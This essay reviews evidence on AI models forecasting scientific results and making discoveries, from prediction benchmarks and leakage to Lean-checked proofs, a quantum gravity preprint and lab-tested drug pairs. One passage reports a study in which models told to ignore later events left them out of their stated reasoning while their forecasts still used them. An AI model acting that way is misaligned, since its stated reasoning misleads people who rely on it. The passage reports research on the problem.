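*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested this with 405 questions that experts wrote from biology, chemistry and physics papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its result as a choice between three or four options, a number or a written answer. Fifteen language models without web search got between 14% and 26% right. Human specialists who answered questions in their own subfields got about 20%. Because 40% of the questions were multiple choice, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would have scored 10–13%. The best models did slightly better than the specialists but were still wrong about three times in four.

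An earlier test had looked far more promising. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, in which each question shows two versions of a recent neuroscience abstract, the original and one with an altered finding. The experts chose the version they thought was real. For the models, the researchers calculated how probable each version was under the model and counted the more probable one as its choice. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the models scored 81% and the experts 63%. A model with extra training on neuroscience papers reached 86%.

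BrainBench is easier than predicting a result from an experiment's design because the model is always shown the right answer, and an altered finding may fit badly with the rest of its abstract. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did well. A model may therefore be able to score well using general patterns in scientific prose, even if it could not have predicted the result from the design.

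*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising an answer and predicting one. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. When a question named an advance and offered four ways of achieving it, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, none of the six models scored above 53%, and guessing would have given 50%.

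For example, one question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. Researchers did show this, but GPT-5.4 had answered no, on the grounds that such a specific claim was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible, but it applies to every specific claim, true or false. The answer also depends on whether anybody does the study in time, as in a time-split test, so a wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the model misjudged the drug.

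Clinical trials make for clearer questions, because researchers state in advance what they will measure. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a drug would do significantly better than a comparison such as a placebo. On trials whose results came out after August 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74% when given the results of similar completed trials. This score averages accuracy on the successes and accuracy on the failures, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. When the question was whether a trial would meet one of its stated goals, a small neural network trained on facts such as the trial's phase and number of participants scored 68%, and no language model scored above 63%.

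In early tests by Wang and colleagues, adding animal and observational studies consistently made the models' forecasts of trial results worse. Adding results from similar trials helped a little, but the models tended to miss small differences that mattered. One model found a closely related earlier trial but did not account for the new trial enrolling the kind of patients the earlier one had excluded.

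In SciPredict, background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Most models also did worse when the researchers left out facts that the models had already learned, so models evidently don't always use a relevant fact unless someone points it out.

### Surveys, economics and AI research

Models have done better at predicting how people respond to messages and policies. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of fictional Americans and asked how each would answer a survey after seeing a message. The predicted effect was the difference between two simulated groups' average answers. Across 476 effects from 70 real experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters' predictions did.

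The final version, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It adds 15 very large studies with 606 effects. The correlations for these studies were lower, but still comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

A high correlation means that the model's predictions tend to be larger where the real effects are larger, but the predictions can still be far off. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also exaggerate effects, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. Combining human and model forecasts worked better than using either alone.

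Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well newer models predict the size of an effect. The models received the plans economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. Vivalt expressed forecasts and results in standard deviations (SD), which compare an effect with how much people ordinarily differ. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

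These errors are small partly because most of the effects are small. Predicting no effect every time would have produced a mean squared error of 0.040. Astra's was 0.021, a reduction of a little under half. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trials, which cannot be forecast. Where Vivalt could correct for this, the error was 0.038 for predicting no effect and 0.015 for Astra. The sample also overrepresents studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and only about a tenth of the original questions matched a published result closely enough to use.

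Experiments in AI research are mostly computations, but they can still be slow and expensive. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a program that searched for papers. Training for the task seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on such comparisons matched or beat much larger general ones.

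### When the answer leaks

All these scores would be too high if the models had already seen the results. A result can leak into a model's training text, or a search tool can find it while the model is making its forecast.

Leaks through search are hard to prevent. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of general forecasting, examined search services that are supposed to exclude anything published after a given date. One let through every undated page, and these made up 61% of its results. The test measures errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. With filtered results from that service, Google's Gemini scored 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market scored without leaks.

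The same thing happens in drug research. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) had six models rank possible drug targets with help from a knowledge graph. With today's graph, five of them clearly beat a simple ranking based on the history of earlier trials. Most of the improvement came from the graph's record of the trial they were supposed to predict. Without that leaked evidence, the models did about as well as the simple ranking.

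Leaks distort the scores most on surprising results. If a model gives a 90% chance to something that then happens, its Brier score is 0.01, which a leak could improve only to 0. If it had given a 20% chance instead, its score would be 0.64, and a leak could improve it far more. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) confirmed this by training two copies of a model on the same documents and showing the outcomes to only one. The more often that copy had seen the outcomes, the better it scored, and the improvement was greatest on hard questions.

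*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model told to ignore later events may leave them out of its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. Researchers therefore try to test models on results that appeared after the training data ends. Vivalt also switched off web access, asked the models to report any result they could recall, and repeated the comparison without the papers they had forecast best. The models still beat the average of the other papers.

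The papers in Sehwag and colleagues' test start in April 2025, but according to Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge runs to August of that year, so its training data may have included some of the results. That would have raised its score, yet its accuracy was still low.

Comparing a model's accuracy on results from before and after its training ended can show whether it had already seen the earlier results, but only if the two sets of questions are equally hard. Wang and colleagues suspected that Opus 4.5 had seen earlier results because it correctly predicted whether trials would meet their goals 80% of the time in an older set and 58% of the time in a newer one. But the accuracy of GPT-5, which they did not suspect of having seen the older results, fell almost as much, from 78% to 58%. Most of Opus 4.5's drop therefore probably occurred because the newer questions were harder.

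The cleanest way to test a model's forecasts is to collect them before anyone publishes the results. CT Open now does this every three months, using an automatic search to remove trials whose results were already public. When researchers checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, they found one possible leak, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

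A model that is often wrong could still save work if its confidence indicated which predictions were likely to be right. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

In SciPredict, human experts and models rated how answerable each question was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer and about 80% of the time on those they rated easiest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave a question. But they did better on questions the experts had rated as answerable, so people could help decide which of a model's forecasts to use.

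Other tests found better calibration. In BrainBench, the models were more often right when they assigned one version of the abstract a much higher probability than the other. Vivalt asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75–83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. Some of the disagreement between tests may come from how they measured confidence, whether by asking a model to rate it from 1 to 5, measuring the probabilities the model assigns, or asking for a range. The subjects also differ, and effects in economics may vary less than results in chemistry.

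Good calibration still doesn't reveal which results will be surprising. Suppose a model gives 100 expected results a 90% chance each, and 90 of them occur. Its calibration is perfect, but the forecasts don't identify the ten exceptions. Researchers would learn the most from those ten, because by the measure of information used earlier, a result with a 90% chance carries about 0.15 bits and one with a 10% chance carries about 3.3.

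Models may also be worse at predicting results that depart from familiar patterns. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examines programs that predict people's behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. These programs often relied on accidental patterns in the data. Under new experimental conditions, their predictions could be very wrong or even reverse the true relationship, and standard checks had not revealed the problem.

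*The AI interviewer* describes a study in which GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. For example, a drug might help only patients with a certain gene. Researchers often run experiments to find such exceptions.

### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypotheses, or 5%, are true. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones would select 40 of the 50 true hypotheses, but also 190 of the 950 false ones. The share that are true would therefore rise from 5% of all the hypotheses to 17% of the 230 selected.

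An accuracy of 80% on a test can overstate how well a predictor would pick out true new hypotheses, because many tests have a large share of true answers. BrainBench, for example, always pairs one true abstract with one false one. If half of 1,000 hypotheses were true, a predictor that judged 80% of both the true and the false ones correctly would select 400 true ones and 100 false ones, so 80% of its selections would be true. New hypotheses are usually much less likely to be true, which would lower that percentage.

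If researchers skipped the experiments and accepted all 230 selected hypotheses, 83% of them would be false. For 95% of the selected hypotheses to be true, the predictor would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Running it again would add little, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%.

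An experiment can correct the predictor because it brings in new evidence. If each experiment detects 80% of true effects and wrongly finds an effect in 5% of cases where none exists, testing the 230 hypotheses would give positive results for 32 true ones and about 10 false ones, so about 77% of the positive results would be correct.

The predictor is far more useful for deciding what to test first. A laboratory that can run only 100 of the same experiments would detect about 4 true hypotheses by choosing at random from the full 1,000, and about 14 by choosing from the 230. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested this kind of ordering in AI research, using over 2,600 records of past experiments. Models predicted which changes to an AI system would work best, and an automatic research program could test only a fixed number of them. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger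 when the models drew on lessons from earlier experiments of the same kind, and 11.6% larger when the lessons came from other kinds of experiment.

Skipping an experiment can still make sense when a forecast would replace a worse guess. Governments often have to choose a policy before anyone can run a trial, and Vivalt argues that a forecast then only needs to be better than what people would otherwise have believed. But researchers should not report a forecast in the literature as a measurement. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in the taz report, fears that simulated results will be used in later simulations and that errors will build up.

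Predictions can also make a real experiment more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls simulated participants unreliable replacements for people and instead uses the predictions as extra measurements in randomised experiments. For example, a model could predict each student's exam score before a teaching trial begins. Researchers would then subtract the predictions from the actual scores and compare the remainders in the two groups. Good predictions remove some of the differences unrelated to the teaching, so the trial may need fewer students.

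Bad predictions make such a trial less precise but don't bias it, as long as the predictions are unrelated to who received the treatment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that leaked results could break this condition, because outcomes partly depend on the treatment.

A laboratory that always follows the predictor will never find the ten true hypotheses the predictor rejects. If models are worst at predicting surprising results, many of the ten will contradict what the literature suggests. Researchers could test some rejected hypotheses at random to find out what they are missing, but this is expensive because only 10 of the 770 rejected hypotheses are true. They would need to test about 77 to include one true hypothesis on average.

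## What has AI found where no laboratory is needed?

A laboratory rarely has the resources to test every hypothesis, but mathematicians can often check every attempted proof, because checking a proof requires no measurement and usually takes far less work than finding one. A program can therefore fail thousands of times without misleading anyone, as long as a reliable checker reviews its output.

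Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes a 2024 example in which Meta trained a model to look for Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system moves, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. A suitable one shows that the system is stable. Mathematicians have no general recipe for finding these functions, but they can often check a candidate with algebra. Meta's model found one for 10.1% of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms.

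### What Lean checks

Lean can check longer arguments by computer. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's language, with every term defined, and then writes the proof. No matter who or what wrote the proof, Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, rejects it if any step does not follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems.

Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem proved is the one intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who left out the word "positive" could disprove the resulting statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would rightly accept the disproof, and a person would have to notice that it does not refute Fermat's claim.

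IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that experts must also look for hidden assumptions. A Lean user can declare any claim to be an axiom, including the theorem itself, and then prove the theorem in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so this is easy to catch if somebody checks the list. But Lean cannot determine whether the theorem has already been published or is worth knowing.

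### Forgotten papers and new proofs

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than 1,000 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site lists a problem as "open" if Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. According to SoylentNews, the researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of their posts.

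Bloom had not known of the solutions, but they were already in the mathematical literature. Finding them was still useful, because papers on one problem may be scattered and use different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao saw this kind of search as the most immediate use of AI in his field.

The episode also bears on later claims, because a model may have seen a forgotten proof during training and reproduce it without anyone recognising it. Lean would accept the proof whether the model had derived it or reproduced it, so only a search of the literature can distinguish the two cases.

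In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had taken six hours to solve Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. The problem is, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain numbers. A proof checker confirmed the result, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that Aristotle solved the easier of two versions of the problem. Tao explained that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them.

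Without that condition, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known result about increasing lists of whole numbers that start with 1. If no number on the list exceeds the sum of all earlier numbers by more than 1, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers on the list. Mathematicians had overlooked this shortcut for years. Aristotle's proof was correct, but Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition problem.

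Google DeepMind went further in 2026 with a system that combined language models with Lean. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Two of them had been open for 56 years. The proofs are findings if nobody had published them before, and Lean's check is good evidence that they are correct. The age of the problems is weaker evidence that they were hard, because a problem can stay open for decades when few people have tried it, as problem 124 suggests. Solving nine problems would also be more impressive if the system had attempted 20 than if it had attempted several hundred.

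The Erdős unit distance conjecture was fairly well known, so neglect is less likely to explain why it had remained open. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the conjecture.

### A fluid that breaks down

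On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a much harder problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν measures its viscosity, and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The viscosity term tends to even out differences in speed, while (u · ∇)u can concentrate them. The second equation means that the fluid neither expands nor compresses.

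Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, lists four statements and accepts a proof of any one. According to statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts. According to C and D, a flow can break down for some smooth starting state and smooth outside force.

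Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The proof describes a vortex that spins faster as it tightens towards a point, while its total energy stays finite. A proof of C and D would not by itself settle A and B. It also would not mean that real water will reach infinite speed, since the equations treat a fluid as continuous and real water consists of molecules.

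IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the search. First, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

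The agents could use stored material from the internet, and OpenAI had heard rumours that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem. IBTimes Australia reports that these rumours prompted the project, while Mint dates its start to 28 August, four days before OpenAI heard them. The rumours would not have given the agents a proof, but they may have persuaded OpenAI to commit 10,000 agents to the problem.

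Alpöge and Buckmaster had in fact worked on the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had solved that problem first. Other rumours concerned the origins of OpenAI's proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations.

On the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) contrasted the company's press call with the Lean proofs that Alpöge and Buckmaster had already published. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), links to both a written proof and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though they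 still had to examine it. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, and Understanding AI's report on it treated both solutions as genuine.

### Seven hundred results at once

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, calls it a "slopocalypse" in his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI had warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

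At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need almost 14 years to check them all by hand. Lean can speed up the search for errors, but not the search for earlier work. The verdicts on originality in *What the Machine Invented* also need checking, because the forgotten Erdős papers show how easily a known result can pass for a new one.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function can be written as a sum over all the positive whole numbers or as a product over all the primes:

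ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 he proposed that a is exactly ½ at all the other zeros. If so, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Checking individual zeros can never prove his proposal, because there are infinitely many.

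Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, but no ordinary paper. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98–99%, but said somebody had to check that the code proved the intended hypothesis.

Volunteers did this within a day. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and found they matched. Several proof checkers then verified the steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so malicious code in the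 original files could not interfere. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then certified both the statement and the proof.

The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. The distinction matters because mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume one hypothesis or the other. Proving the classical hypothesis makes the many published theorems that assume it unconditional. Theorems that assume the generalized version still depend on Alpöge's wider claim.

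The certified theorem is a finding, but it has not yet brought much understanding. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Maynard is "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem, but he notes that no human yet fully understands the proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

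Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach over several months, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. For example, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude proposed how long a chain of steps called theta lifts should be. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of a rival proof. He had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI, and Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, found it credible.

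The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### Quantum gravity

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a preprint on quantum gravity appeared without a Lean proof. Physicists describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, and describe particles and the other forces with quantum mechanics. When they apply quantum mechanics to gravity too, the usual calculations produce infinities that physicists cannot remove.

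Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposes a way to avoid this for empty space without matter. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran lists Stanford University as his affiliation and also works at OpenAI. He developed the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens of computing that OpenAI provided. The method has four main steps:

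1. Choose two events, one later than the other. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond.
2. Solve some of Einstein's equations, known as the constraints, on the diamond's boundary. This leaves only the quantities that can vary freely.
3. Turn those quantities into quantum ones by changing the rules that relate them. In ordinary mechanics, for example, the rule {x, p} = 1 for position and momentum becomes xp − px = iħ, where ħ is a constant that sets the scale of quantum effects.
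4. Join neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of every quantum state that they could share at their common boundary.

Chandrasekaran reports a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the quanta of gravity, appears and disappears. If he first expands the calculation in powers of the gravitational constant, as physicists usually do, he gets infinity. A much simpler integral shows how this can happen:

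∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

For g = 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But expanding the fraction in powers of g before integrating makes the first term the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the method, and Chandrasekaran argues that something similar is true in his calculation.

He also recovers a known formula for the entropy of a black hole (a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units) and a known correction to it. These checks are useful because failing them would count against a theory. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the checks only compare one theory with others. Chandrasekaran also knew the answers in advance, and they had been published, so a model could have learned them.

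*Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a mostly hostile reception. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the preprint did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. He had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. That list needs checking as much as the preprint does, and Oppenheim supports a rival theory. Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt and said he had seen thousands of similar claims, none of which had held up. That is a good reason to start with low expectations, but it does not identify an error in the preprint.

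The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that the preprint offers no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by how much it contains and thought the same work would have taken years before AI.

*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian news article, reports a more specific criticism. In general relativity, physical results must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that Chandrasekaran assumes this property as an axiom for his quantum theory without proving that a consistent theory with the required properties exists. If so, one of his main results is in doubt, because he uses the property to show that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent quantum states. Chandrasekaran says an appendix shows that his starting theory satisfies the axioms, an argument specialists will have to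 judge. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that, according to a footnote, one step towards showing that states exist inside the diamond is heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven.

Peer review may not catch errors in AI-generated ideas. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a December 2025 blog post by Woit, discusses an article in *Physics Letters B* based on an idea from GPT-5. The article had passed review before Oppenheim concluded that the idea was wrong.

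AI has done better in physics when the question was narrower. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He chose one that people could state clearly but had failed to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand. The question was about what an accepted theory implies, so a correct calculation could answer it.

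AI may also help physicists work outside their specialities. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used Astra to extend a 1998 result about placing certain particles on a grid of points in space and time. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written a paper on that subject. Astra supplied long, rigorous arguments and carried out checks in Lean, a role that Woit compares in *AI and Chiral Fermions* to that of a mathematician collaborator.

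Even if Chandrasekaran's argument were flawless, it would show only that his theory is consistent. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours.

### The sketchbook and the footnote

Historians have no proof checker either, but they can sometimes confirm a guess easily once they know where to look. Yale University's Beinecke Library owns a sketchbook from 1808 with 34 pages of drawings of a journey from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior and back. The artist did not sign them, and thousands of people made similar journeys. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries had been trying to identify the artist since 2022.

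In October 2026 Humphries gave images of the sketchbook to an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and mentioned two possible artists. After 22 minutes, the model rejected both and named the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had become a British army officer. Humphries had never heard of Chabot. Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Humphries at first suspected the model had made up the answer.

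CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě* gives the chain of clues. Humphries's two candidates had been elsewhere on the dates of the drawings. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, records that Chabot left for the west on 6 June 1808, which fits a drawing of the Ottawa River made five days later. A published letter placed him at Fort St. Joseph. A footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 dissertation on aristocrats who fled the French Revolution mentions Chabot's travel diary, part of which was on microfilm at Cleveland State University. The model gave some of this explanation afterwards, so it may not match how the search went. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* notes that Humphries finds the model's workings partly unclear.

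Swanson looked for this kind of gap. A specialist in French exiles knew about the diary, and historians of the fur trade knew the places in the drawings, but they had little reason to read one another's work.

The attribution to Chabot was only a hypothesis until somebody read his diary. Humphries ordered copies from Cleveland and from a private archive in France. The handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. On 18 June 1808, after reaching Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, and he described the view in one of the drawings.

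The evidence had to be strong because so many people could have been the artist. If 3,000 travellers had been equally likely, the odds for Chabot would have started at 1 to 2,999, and the evidence would have to favour him by about 57,000 to 1 to make him 95% likely to be the artist. The dates of his journey are part of that evidence, but the model had already used some of them to choose him. The handwriting and the diary entry were new tests that he could have failed, and few other travellers would have passed both.

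Nobody made a new measurement. The diary was already in the historical record, but apparently not in a form the model could read, so a person had to fetch it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same artist in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. That result alone would have left Humphries with a plausible name and no obvious way to test it.

The attribution rests mainly on Humphries's own comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) reports that Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown and that nobody has published an independent check. The sketchbook was also the best result from several attempts. 24 Канал's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року* reports that some of Humphries's other questions about fur-trade sources produced only cautious guesses.

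## What happens when ideas drawn from existing records reach the laboratory?

Humphries could check his answer by ordering a diary, but no archive records how two drugs together affect a cancer cell if nobody has ever combined them. Any claim about their combined effect remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Several groups have now tested language models' proposals in the laboratory and counted how many the experiments supported.

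### Drug pairs for breast-cancer cells

Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would kill MCF7 breast-cancer cells and spare MCF10A cells, which come from breast tissue but do not form tumours. They wanted affordable drugs, with at least one in each pair that doctors do not use against cancer.

GPT-4 used what it had learned in training to propose 12 drug pairs to test on MCF7 breast cancer cells. The drugs are normally used for conditions such as malaria, gout and high cholesterol. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although others had already tested several of the drugs individually on MCF7 cells. They tested all 12 pairs, so no expert had filtered out the weak ones.

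They scored each pair by how much more it did than the better of its two drugs alone:

score = average over doses of [effect of A and B together − larger of (effect of A, effect of B)]

If one drug stops 30% of the cells, the other stops 20%, and the pair stops 35%, the score at that dose is 5. Five of the 12 pairs had positive average scores. Three of them also beat both positive controls, pairs of standard cancer drugs the researchers expected to work. The antifungal itraconazole with the blood-pressure drug atenolol scored highest, at 4.83. The cholesterol drug simvastatin with the alcoholism drug disulfiram scored 3.29. The better control scored 1.02.

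The controls were not a demanding benchmark. GPT-4 had chosen them at the researchers' request, and one scored −2.59, lower than nine of the 12 new pairs. A pair of good cancer drugs can score badly on this measure if one drug produces nearly all of the effect. The new pairs' scores were also small. By a common rule of thumb, an average between −10 and 10 means that the two drugs' effects roughly add up, rather than that the drugs strengthen each other.

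The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four it proposed had positive scores. Three pairs from the first round scored above zero again when retested. The pair with the highest first-round score, itraconazole with atenolol, was not among them, so that score comes from a single screen. When asked for a third set, GPT-4 proposed three pairs, one of which had already failed in the first round.

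Some of GPT-4's reasons were wrong. One was that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes, but the drug does this to fungi by blocking ergosterol production, and human cells do not make ergosterol. When the researchers asked directly whether mammalian cells make it, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Another was that cimetidine would help by reducing stomach acid, but cells in a dish are not exposed to stomach acid. The cimetidine pair failed, but an itraconazole pair came first despite its faulty explanation, so a good result does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

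### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, a system from Google DeepMind, divides the work among several agents built on the Gemini model. According to an article republished by the technology site Stuff, one agent criticises hypotheses as a peer reviewer would, while others run tournaments in which models debate which of two hypotheses is better. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players. Thakur (2026) writes in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that the system draws on papers, web searches and databases of chemicals and proteins. Researchers set the goal and decide which proposals to test.

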